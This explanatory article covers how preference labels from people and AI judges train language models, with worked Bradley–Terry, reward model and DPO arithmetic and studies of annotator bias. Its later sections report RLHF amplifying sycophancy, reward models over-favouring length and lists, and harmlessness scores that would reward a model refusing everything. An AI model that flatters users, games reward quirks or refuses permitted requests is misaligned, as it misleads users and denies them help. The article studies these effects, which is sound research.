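# Human and AI-generated preference labels for aligning language models

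## What a preference label is and how it trains a model

A preference label records which of two replies to the same prompt a reader judged better. Developers collect these labels in large numbers and use them late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example replies. Neither step teaches the model which of several acceptable replies is better. Preference labels supply that information, and they matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or tone. The reader can be a person or another language model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly replacing human labels with model-made ones because human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

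The usual reason for asking people to compare replies, rather than write ideal ones, is that telling a good reply from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models. Lambert gives this reason in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on the method.

### One pair and its label

Suppose a user tells a model that their manager read out their mistake in front of the whole team, that they feel sick about it, and that they need help writing her an email. The model produces two replies. In reply A, it first says that most people would find this upsetting, then gives a short draft. In reply B, it first says that this happens in every job, then gives a draft of about the same quality with a numbered list of tips. The two replies are a preference pair. An annotator, a person paid to label, reads both and picks A.

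The training set stores the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply, but usually not the reason for the choice. The annotator may have picked A because B dismisses the user's feelings, or just because B uses a numbered list and the annotator dislikes them. Lambert points out that both replies may be poor, since the chosen one only has to be better than the other. Some interfaces ask how strong the preference is, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers often reduce the answer to a plain A or B before training.

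Labels come from four sources. Annotators, often recruited and managed by a specialist company, compare replies under written instructions. Users supply labels when they choose between two replies shown in a product (a thumbs up or down on a single reply is a weaker signal of the same sort). An AI judge, a language model instructed to compare or score replies, can label many pairs at low cost. Developers can also build pairs in which they already know the better reply, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one.

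When people provide the labels and a reinforcement learning step follows, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) if an AI judge provides them instead. The training mathematics is the same in both cases and doesn't include who made the label. This is convenient for engineers, but it also means a bad source can go unnoticed.

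### From labels to scores

Training needs a number to push up, and a label is only a choice. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a reader prefers one reply:

P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of reply A to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two replies score equally, the chance that a reader prefers A is 50%. It rises to 80% if A scores 1.39 higher, and to about 95% if A scores 3 higher. Conversely, if a share p of readers prefers A, the gap in scores is log(p / (1 − p)), where log is the natural logarithm.

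The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences in score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 4.2, for example, has meaning only relative to other scores.

The probability describes a population of readers, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats one annotator's label as a random draw from that population. If 80% of people prefer A, then one annotator in five will pick B without having made a mistake. The model can represent this kind of disagreement, but it handles lasting differences between groups of readers less well, because it assumes one score per reply for everybody. Liu and colleagues warn that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that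 ignoring this can bias the scores. Lambert similarly complains in *Lecture 8* that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with whatever the labelling interface nudged the annotator towards.

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to produce these scores. Developers typically take a language model and replace its output layer with one that gives a single number. For a pair in which the reader chose A, the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

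loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

An untrained reward model that gives both replies the same score has a loss of 0.69 on this pair. If it scores A higher by 1.39, the loss falls to 0.22, and if it scores B higher by the same amount, the loss rises to 1.61. Averaged over many readers of the same pair, the loss is lowest when the gap equals log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of readers who prefer A, so a reward model with enough data and capacity reproduces the readers' split. In practice a pair may get only one label or a few, and the reward model has to generalise across similar pairs. This lets it score replies nobody has labelled, but it also spreads the labellers' habits, such as a taste for lists, to prompts they never saw.

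### From scores to a changed model

The language model under training is called the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual objective for the reinforcement learning step, which is to make the following as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The average is over prompts x and the policy's replies y. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives reply y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It is the average of log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] over the policy's own replies, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. β sets the strength of the penalty on this drift. The reward model is accurate only on replies similar to those it learned from,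 and without the penalty the policy can move to strange replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly, or collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For the pair above, with its reward gap of 1.39, this multiplies the odds of A against B by 4 when β is 1, by 16 when β is 0.5, and by about a million when β is 0.1. Real training never reaches this optimum exactly, but it moves the policy in the same direction, which is why modest differences in the labels can become large differences in behaviour.

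Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around: if the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores can be read off the policy, as β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts one reply's score from the other's. Putting the remainder into the reward model's loss gives

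loss = −log σ( β log[ π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ] − β log[ π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ] )

with A again the chosen reply. Each bracket compares how likely the reply is now with how likely it was at the start. Training raises the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. DPO is much simpler to run. It relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, though, and it takes in the same labels, so it offers no protection if the labels are wrong.

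### Why the kind of error matters

Different kinds of labeling error have very different consequences. Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and that haste or misclicks then flip 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels for A becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the reward gap that the model learns falls from log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The model still scores A higher, as it would for any flip rate below one half, but establishing that A is ahead takes roughly three to four times as many labels as it would without the flips.

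Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a public dataset after replacing some of its labels with random ones. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. Average accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them randomised and 75.7% with half randomised. Because a random label is often correct by chance, randomising half the labels reverses about a fifth of them, close to the worked example. Accuracy approached the 50% expected from guessing only when every label was random, when it fell to 53.2%.

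Errors in preference labels may not be spread evenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that disagreement in preference data is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. It also estimates that 6.09% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-made labels, are noisy. Because that figure is an average, the rate could be much higher on the prompts where a developer most needs guidance, which may well include those that call for judgements of tone.

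Systematic error is the more serious problem. Suppose a judge shares people's view of A and B but adds 2 points for numbered lists, and B has one. The judge's gap is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so it picks A only 35% of the time, and the reward model learns that B is better. A hundred labels from this judge would put the share for A at roughly 35%, and ten thousand would put it within a percentage point of that, which only increases confidence in the wrong order. A smaller bonus reverses only closer pairs. With a bonus of 1 point, the judge would still favor A here, but it would reverse every pair in which between 50% and 73% of people prefer the reply without the list.

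The same reasoning applies when human annotators share a bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could bias many annotators' choices at once. They have not measured this effect, but their worked example is useful whatever the cause. If the rate at which annotators choose one reply over another rises from 50% to 53%, the score gap shifts by 0.12 in that reply's favor. With β at 0.1, this small shift multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing that reply rather than the other by 3.3.

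Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or good advice. In their analysis, a labeller bias carries over into the reward even with unlimited data, and optimisation then strengthens it. They also added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they kept only the top-scoring reply from a sample, larger samples led to more agreement on those prompts and less on the rest. The experiment starts from reward models that were already trained, so it supports the claim that optimisation amplifies the bias better than the claim that labellers caused it.

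Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also examined the labels in training pairs where only one reply used list-style formatting, and found that people had chosen the formatted reply 65.5% of the time. In test pairs rewritten to differ mainly in that feature, models preferred the formatted reply 89.5% of the time. Part of this increase arises because even a small score advantage decides a comparison when nothing else differs. But optimisation exploits small, reliable advantages of this kind. Reward models stayed closest to people's preferences on formatting, whereas on vagueness and jargon they contradicted the human majority more than half the time.

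Xia and colleagues state that an AI judge introduces bias whenever its probability of preferring a reply differs from the human probability. Mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labelled set does not generally remove this bias. Correcting it requires estimating the judge's bias on pairs that people have also labelled, and then subtracting it.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Anyone who plans to replace one rater with another needs to know how often the two agree, but the raw percentage is a poor guide when one answer is rare. If an expert and an AI judge each mark 10 of the same 100 replies as dismissive, and only 3 of those replies are the same, they still agree on 86% of the replies because both mark 83 as not dismissive.

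| | Judge: dismissive | Judge: not dismissive |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: dismissive | 3 | 7 |
| Expert: not dismissive | 7 | 83 |

They agree on 3 + 83 = 86 replies, which sounds respectable. Yet two raters who each marked 10% of the replies at random would agree on about 82: both would say "dismissive" for 1 reply in 100 and "not dismissive" for 81. Kappa removes this expected agreement:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

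A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low kappa here fits the table, where the judge missed seven of the ten replies that the expert marked as dismissive. A judge that never marked anything as dismissive would have higher raw agreement, at 90%, but a kappa of 0. Kappa is low here mainly because dismissive replies are rare. If the two raters had been choosing between A and B, with each reply winning about half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 86% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

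Kappa cannot detect an error that both raters share. If the expert and the judge both prefer numbered lists, they will often agree, their kappa will be high, and the reward model will learn to favour lists. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that when annotators work under the same conditions, quality control based on agreement does not remove a bias they share.

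## Collecting preference labels from people

Developers usually buy human preference labels from data companies. According to Lambert, a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with the labels delivered over six weeks. Before labeling starts, the developer and the company have to agree on who the labelers will be, what instructions they will follow, which replies they will compare and how they will record their choices. Each decision affects the labels, and some of the effects are measurable.

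### Choosing who labels

Crowd-work platforms such as Prolific, where people sign up for short paid tasks, are a cheap source of preference labels. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 Prolific workers £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Before platform fees, wages came to about £15,750, or 23p for each of the 68,371 replies the workers scored.

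Annotators of harder material must be able to tell whether a reply is right. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset whose annotators needed a relevant degree to label science questions, software engineering experience to label code, and fluency to label other languages. Annotators of Meta's Community Alignment dataset earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

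A product's users can provide preference labels without pay, and they judge replies to questions they actually have. But they are not a cross-section of the public. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks its users to choose between two replies. Of those users, 88.6% had a college degree, and their median age was 31.

A HelpSteer3 annotator reads about 1,000 words for each label (on average, 2,638 characters of conversation and two replies of 1,695 characters each), so five minutes is a fair guess for careful work. At Meta's rates, each label would then cost $2.30 to $7.50 in wages. With three to five annotators per pair, $500,000 would cover roughly 13,000 to 71,000 pairs if it all went to wages, and fewer after the vendor took its share.

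Even teams that can pay for human labels may struggle to get them. Lambert describes vendors as short of annotators and inclined to favour customers with large budgets and famous brands. Buyers have to book mathematics and coding specialists weeks ahead, and the default contract often forbids them to publish the data. Many new teams skip human labels and use AI feedback or another team's reward model.

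### Instructions and candidate replies

HelpSteer3 annotators follow several pages of guidelines. They first flag tasks that nobody should rate. They then score each of the two replies from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. After scoring, they choose between the replies and justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. They may use a search engine but not a language model.

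The flags matter to anyone planning to collect labels for tone. Annotators use them to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and one example in the guidelines is a question from someone who feels depressed or suicidal. None of the five scales covers warmth or respect. A reward model trained on these labels can therefore learn about tone only indirectly, from the responses annotators judged helpful, and it has no labels for some of the prompts where tone matters most.

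Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM participants no guidance on what makes a reply good, because they wanted people's own preferences. This makes disagreement between participants more informative, but it also makes it hard to tell unusual taste from carelessness.

The replies should ideally come from the policy or a closely related model, which engineers call on-policy data. According to Lambert, this is because each model has its own writing style, and labels on another model's replies transfer less well. Wang and colleagues instead drew on 17 models and took the two replies in each pair from different ones. This approach suits a public dataset, which has to serve many policies, better than it suits a developer with one policy.

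Replies sampled from a single model may be too alike. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four replies from each of 21 models and checked which values the replies expressed. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values, such as religious belief. When they asked for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single request, the share rose to 60%. The same problem could arise with tone. If a policy always opens with sympathy, annotators never see a dismissive alternative, and the policy can't learn the difference from their labels, however many they provide. However, replies written to be varied are less typical of the policy, so the data are less on-policy. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues used three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary one in the opening turn of each conversation.

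### The interface and the scale

Annotators normally see the replies side by side, and small features of the display can sway them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back two years later and showed them replies from four models, each placed at random in one of four panels. The reply in the last panel won 28.6% of the time, against an expected 25%. Random placement stops such a bias from favouring any one model. The effect of loading time is harder to remove. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer the reply that took longer to load, and its researchers suspect that people mistake delay for thought.

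Lambert describes two common scales. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale has no tie. A tie option lets annotators report that two replies are equally good, but it also lets them avoid a difficult choice. Without it, they have to guess when the replies are equal, which does little harm only if many people label the pair. Scale AI splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad", which helps developers find prompts where the policy fails outright.

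HelpSteer3's preference scale has six levels and no tie, and vendors may not use it in the same way. The annotators managed by Scale AI mostly chose "better", whereas those from a second vendor, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently or that Translated's prompts may have been easier. Developers would be unwise to pool strength ratings from different vendors until they know which explanation is right.

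Annotators can also score each reply separately instead of comparing replies. PRISM participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. Scores capture how strongly someone feels, and a developer can turn them into rankings but not the reverse. However, scoring demands more of the annotator, and two people who like a reply equally may give it different scores, such as 70 and 50.

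Preference labels are noisy. In PRISM-X, participants scored and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and they gave their highest score to their top-ranked model only 68.8% of the time. Chance would give 25%, so the two methods clearly measure something in common, but people still contradicted themselves in nearly a third of cases. There is therefore little reason to expect an AI judge to predict a person's favourite much more reliably than that person does. Lambert reports that developers usually train on comparisons and keep scores as supplementary information.

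### Whole conversations and the prompt's author

Most labels concern the last reply in a conversation. Labelling every reply yields more data from the same conversation, but the later labels may be less informative. In PRISM, the model that a participant scored highest in the first turn supplied both replies in every later turn. These later replies were more alike than those in the first turn and received closer scores.

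Judgments based on a first reply can also mislead. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. After a redesign let visitors continue the conversation and vote again, LMArena (2025) found that counting the later votes lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raised that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In PRISM-X, by contrast, four models ranked in the same order whether people judged one reply or a conversation of several turns. Judgments of whole conversations therefore seem worthwhile as an occasional check, but they are less useful as training data because a single verdict on ten replies doesn't show which reply led to it.

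Lambert, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should also label the replies. Someone who has just stated an opinion may reward the reply that agrees with it. Having someone else label the replies avoids this, but it makes live conversation impractical, since the labeller has to choose a reply before the next turn. For tone, there is a stronger argument for having the prompt's writer do the labelling, because only the person who wrote to the model about a humiliating meeting knows whether the reply felt dismissive. Zhang and colleagues collected labels both on fixed prompts shared by many annotators and on prompts that annotators wrote themselves. This takes more work to organise, but it lets a developer compare the two kinds of judgement.

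### Delivery and rejection

In Lambert's account, the vendor delivers labels every week. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer should expect to throw away a larger share of those batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. This timetable works only if the developer can train on each batch and test the result as soon as the batch arrives. Otherwise, the developer may spend the final weeks paying for comparisons between replies from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used to train a final model.

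Several checks can catch poor work. Zhang and colleagues put annotators through a training phase, inserted attention tests and had people audit the written explanations. Wang and colleagues relied more on having three to five annotators label every pair. They dropped a pair if any annotator judged both replies invalid. Otherwise they kept the three labels that agreed most closely. If those three were more than two points apart, they discarded the pair; if not, they averaged the labels and rounded the result.

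This produces tidy data, but it can delete real disagreement. Suppose five annotators label a pair −3, −1, +1, +2 and +2, where a negative number favours reply 1. The procedure keeps the last three labels and records a clear preference for reply 2, although two of the five annotators preferred reply 1. A 60–40 split implies a modest score gap of 0.41, but the reward model is not trained on that split. It is also not trained on the pairs that Wang and colleagues removed as probably too subjective, which likely include pairs that differ mainly in tone.

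The filtering also affects the reported agreement. HelpSteer3 has a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to removing outlying labels and disputed pairs. The figure covers only the labels that remained, so a developer who copies the recruitment but not the filtering should expect a lower one.

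### Open datasets and the people behind them

| Dataset | Size | Labellers | Overlap and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless data (2022) | 169,352 comparisons, all in English | 115 | One labeller per prompt |
| PRISM (2024) | 68,371 scored replies in 8,011 conversations | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Each person scores replies to their own prompts |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs, about a fifth of them multilingual | Over 6,400 in 77 countries and regions | Three to five per pair; weighted kappa 0.89 after filtering |
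| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 comparisons, 66% not in English | 3,603 in five countries | At least ten on each of 2,582 prompts |

Anthropic's dataset was among the first to cover general requests, and it is now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues criticise its weak models, simple prompts and limited quality control. Each prompt had only one labeller, so the dataset can't be used to calculate agreement between labellers. HelpSteer3 is the better starting point for training a general reward model. When it appeared, reward models trained on it beat the best previous results on two public tests by about ten percentage points.

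PRISM and Community Alignment are more useful for studying disagreement. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to rank 21 models by participants' scores, and the order depended on which participants they counted. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Even the model that US participants chose most often would be chosen only 45% of the time from a set of four. When a random sample of 100 white participants picked the model for everyone, the average outcome for the US sample was better than when a representative 100 picked it, but non-white participants did worse. A model can therefore do well on average and still serve one group badly. However, PRISM probably overstates how much people would disagree over an ordinary email, because it steered them towards values and controversy.

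Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday requests, such as travel tips. Each person chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, so hiring annotators country by country would not capture all of the disagreement. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers clustered around secular and individualist values and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Because the researchers deliberately chose replies that differed in values, the survey measures how people divide when a reply raises a question of values, but not how often replies raise one.

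PRISM-X suggests that pooled labels are useful even when people disagree this much. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's PRISM labels and another that also adapted to each participant's own. In a comparison of first replies from four models, the personalised one won 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5% and the starting model, before this training, 22.0%. Most of the improvement came from preferences that people shared. Two years after the original labels were collected, 92% of participants agreed that their description of how an AI should behave still reflected their wishes.

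### Measured faults in human labels

People's preference for longer replies is the best-documented bias in these labels. In Scale AI's data, a reply 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The pattern also appears with smaller differences. In PRISM-X, where first replies averaged roughly 300 characters, the odds that a participant picked a reply were 57% higher for every extra 100 characters of length.

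The usual way to detect such effects is to add style to the Bradley–Terry model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena estimated

P(A over B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ · z )

where s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, z is the difference in a style feature between their replies, and γ is the pull of that feature. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, then normalised. The estimated γ was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of extra length thus multiplied a reply's odds of winning by 1.28, and one unit of extra lists by only 1.03. When LMSYS left length out, the figure for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent taste for lists in these votes was a taste for longer replies. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude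 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

A developer can run the same regression on a new batch of labels before training on them. The result needs careful interpretation because longer replies often contain more. In PRISM-X, with length held constant, a reply's specificity was the strongest predictor of a high score, and sycophantic replies also scored higher. Fully correcting for length could therefore remove some legitimate preference for detail.

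LMArena later extended the method to emoji and tone. A language model sorted replies into five tones, from very positive to very negative, and counted dismissiveness as a sign of negative tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them. Models with an expressive style, such as Grok-3, dropped in the ranking once the regression accounted for tone and emoji. These are again correlations, and cheerful replies may have been better in other ways. But training on raw votes of this kind will probably make a model more cheerful.

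There is less evidence about fatigue. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models in PRISM to keep replies to 50 words, partly to spare participants, but this precaution doesn't show how much fatigue affects labels. A developer could measure the effect by repeating some pairs early and late in a session, then checking whether annotators contradict themselves more or rely more on response length as they tire.

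Some crowd workers use AI models to do their tasks. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that workers used a language model for 33–46% of the 46 summaries, using a classifier trained on older human summaries and new ChatGPT ones. They then checked the classifier's results against logs of workers' typing and pasting. The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

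In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific and again estimated that about a third of workers used AI. In a second round with 720 workers, an estimated 27.6% used AI when there were no precautions, compared with 15.9% of those who were directly asked not to use it and saw the text as an image they couldn't copy. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 whose speed or pasted text revealed AI use admitted it.

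These studies measured AI use in writing tasks, and the rate for preference labels could be higher or lower. Choosing A or B takes less effort than writing, so workers gain less by using AI, but the choice leaves no text for a classifier to examine. The estimates are also old. Among the PRISM-X participants, daily use of language models rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, and the Prolific study found that frequent users were the most likely to use AI for the task. Attention tests offer little protection because a chatbot will pass most of them. Written justifications like those in HelpSteer3 give an auditor something to check. Without them, a developer may pay human rates for AI-generated labels and then use them as evidence that an AI judge agrees with people.

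### What a label measures

Even when people label honestly and carefully, their labels record only which reply they would prefer to receive from an AI, which can differ from what they would write themselves. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, call this difference the Turing-test gap, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's answers can pass for a person's.

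Suppose that 80% of people, as before, would rather receive the sympathetic reply A than the dismissive reply B. Suppose also that if people answered the upset employee themselves, half would write something like A and half something like B. A policy that initially imitates people perfectly writes A half the time. At its optimum, the standard training objective raises that share to 80% with β at 1 and to 94% with β at 0.5. Yuan and colleagues measure the gap as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people write and what the trained policy writes, which is 0.22 with β at 1 and 0.75 with β at 0.5. The divergence would be zero only if people had no preference between the replies.

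They tested this with two language models and two collections of forum answers that people had written and voted on. Giving popular answers more weight in training made the models worse at predicting unseen human answers than weighting all answers equally. Giving unpopular answers more weight, or assigning the weights at random, also made them worse. This part of the result is almost mathematically necessary, because any uneven weighting distorts the distribution the model is learning.

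In a second test, whose outcome was less predetermined, Yuan and colleagues built scores that almost always ranked a human-written reply above a model's, then checked whether those scores also predicted which replies people prefer. The scores predicted preferences only weakly in three datasets, including Anthropic's from 2022. Among replies of similar length, they agreed with people's preferences at or below chance.

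DPO had more mixed effects. It moved models away from human writing in all four settings when they had first been trained to imitate the forum answers. When applied to ordinary assistant models, it moved their replies closer to human ones in three of the four settings, apparently because the pairs also served as examples of how people write. All the models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and forum votes are not the same as annotators' labels.

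The gap may not be a fault in an assistant, since people can reasonably want more patience from a machine than they would show others. It matters more to a developer who wants a model to stand in for people, for example as a simulated survey respondent. The gap also means that instructions for judging tone need to specify whether annotators should choose the reply they would send to a friend or the one they would want to receive, since the two questions may produce different labels.

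## Producing preference labels with a model

An AI judge needs instructions, like a human annotator, and its labels depend on how a developer words them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google give a well-documented example in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had a language model relabel pairs of responses that people had already labelled, trained one policy on each set of labels, and asked people to compare the policies' responses. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model from 2023 with no special training in judging.

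### From a pair to a label

The judge model receives a single block of text that begins with instructions. The shortest version tells the model that it is an expert rater and must output 1 or 2 to indicate the better reply. A few worked examples may follow, each with a pair of replies and its label. The text ends with the prompt, the two numbered replies and a phrase such as "Preferred Response=", after which the model's next token should be a number.

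A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so Lee and colleagues take the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. For example, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15 become 0.80 and 0.20. The rescaled pair is a soft label, which carries more information than a bare "1" because it shows how close the decision was.

Having the model reason in writing before it chooses takes an extra step. The developer first replaces the closing phrase with a request to explain which reply is better. The developer then adds the model's explanation and the original closing phrase to the text, and reads the two probabilities as before.

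Because judges can favour a reply for its position, Lee and colleagues repeat the whole procedure with the replies in reverse order and average the results. If reply A to the upset employee gets 0.80 when shown first and 0.50 when shown second, its soft label is 0.65 and reply B's is 0.35.

Averaging stops position from deciding the label, but it can also weaken a real preference. In Bradley–Terry terms, the two readings fit a judge that scores A 0.69 higher than B and adds 0.69 to whichever reply comes first. Without the position bonus, this judge would give A 0.67, so 0.65 is a good approximation. If the bonus were 3, the readings would be 0.98 and 0.09, and their average of 0.53 would still favor A but record almost no preference. Storing both readings is therefore worthwhile, because an average near 0.5 can come from an evenly matched pair or from a judge that mostly followed the order.

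The reward model learns from a soft label through a weighted version of the usual loss:

loss = −0.65 · log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) − 0.35 · log σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) )

The loss is lowest when the gap in scores is log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, the same gap as if 65 of 100 readers had chosen A. But 0.65 is the judge's own probability, not an estimate of the share of people who would choose A. Only a comparison with human labels can show whether it is close to that share.

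### What makes a judge agree with people

Lee and colleagues tested their prompts on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they took 3,000 to 4,000 pairs and counted how often the judge's label matched the human label.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
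| Short instructions, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short instructions, written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Differences between prompts were small. Detailed instructions helped with summaries, where they defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, but hardly at all with dialogue. Examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight of them cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the resulting labels also lowered agreement. The judge's size mattered far more than the prompt. On summaries, agreement fell from 78.0% with PaLM 2 Large to 73.8% with Small and 62.7% with Extra-Small.

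Lee and colleagues tested the model judge only on summary pairs where the annotator had been highly confident. This favors the judge when its 78% agreement with annotators is compared with the 73–77% of summary pairs on which people agree with one another.

Even a small gain in agreement may be worthwhile. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from the prompt with 76.1% agreement and another on labels from the prompt with 78.0%. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. Yet the reward model used to train the second policy predicted human choices less accurately (74.2% against 77.9%). This is only one comparison, but it suggests that reward model accuracy is a poor substitute for testing the trained policy.

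Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. Lambert considers this generally unnecessary unless the task depends on private information, because companies already train leading models extensively for judging.

### AI labels against human labels

For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the judge's labels and one on the original human labels, then used each to train a PaLM 2 Extra-Small policy. The baseline was the same small model before reinforcement learning. Three people assessed each of about 2,000 sets of replies. They ranked the replies in the summary and helpful dialogue tasks, and marked each reply as harmless or harmful in the harmless dialogue task.

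| Result | As measured | Adjusted to equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
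| Harmless replies: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The measured differences between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries and helpful dialogue are not statistically significant. Both trained policies wrote summaries of about 160 characters, and the baseline wrote 132. This difference in length explains more than half of the trained policies' apparent gain on summaries, but length has little effect on the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF.

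On every task, reward models trained on AI labels matched held-out human labels less often than those trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, they matched 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0%. The resulting policies were still no worse, likely because the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on those could score well partly by learning the annotators' habits.

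AI labels did clearly better only on harmlessness, and that result needs careful interpretation because people judged each reply on its own, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review of training methods, cites findings that basic RLAIF made models more harmless but sometimes less correct. Developers who try to reproduce the harmlessness result should therefore also measure helpfulness on the same prompts.

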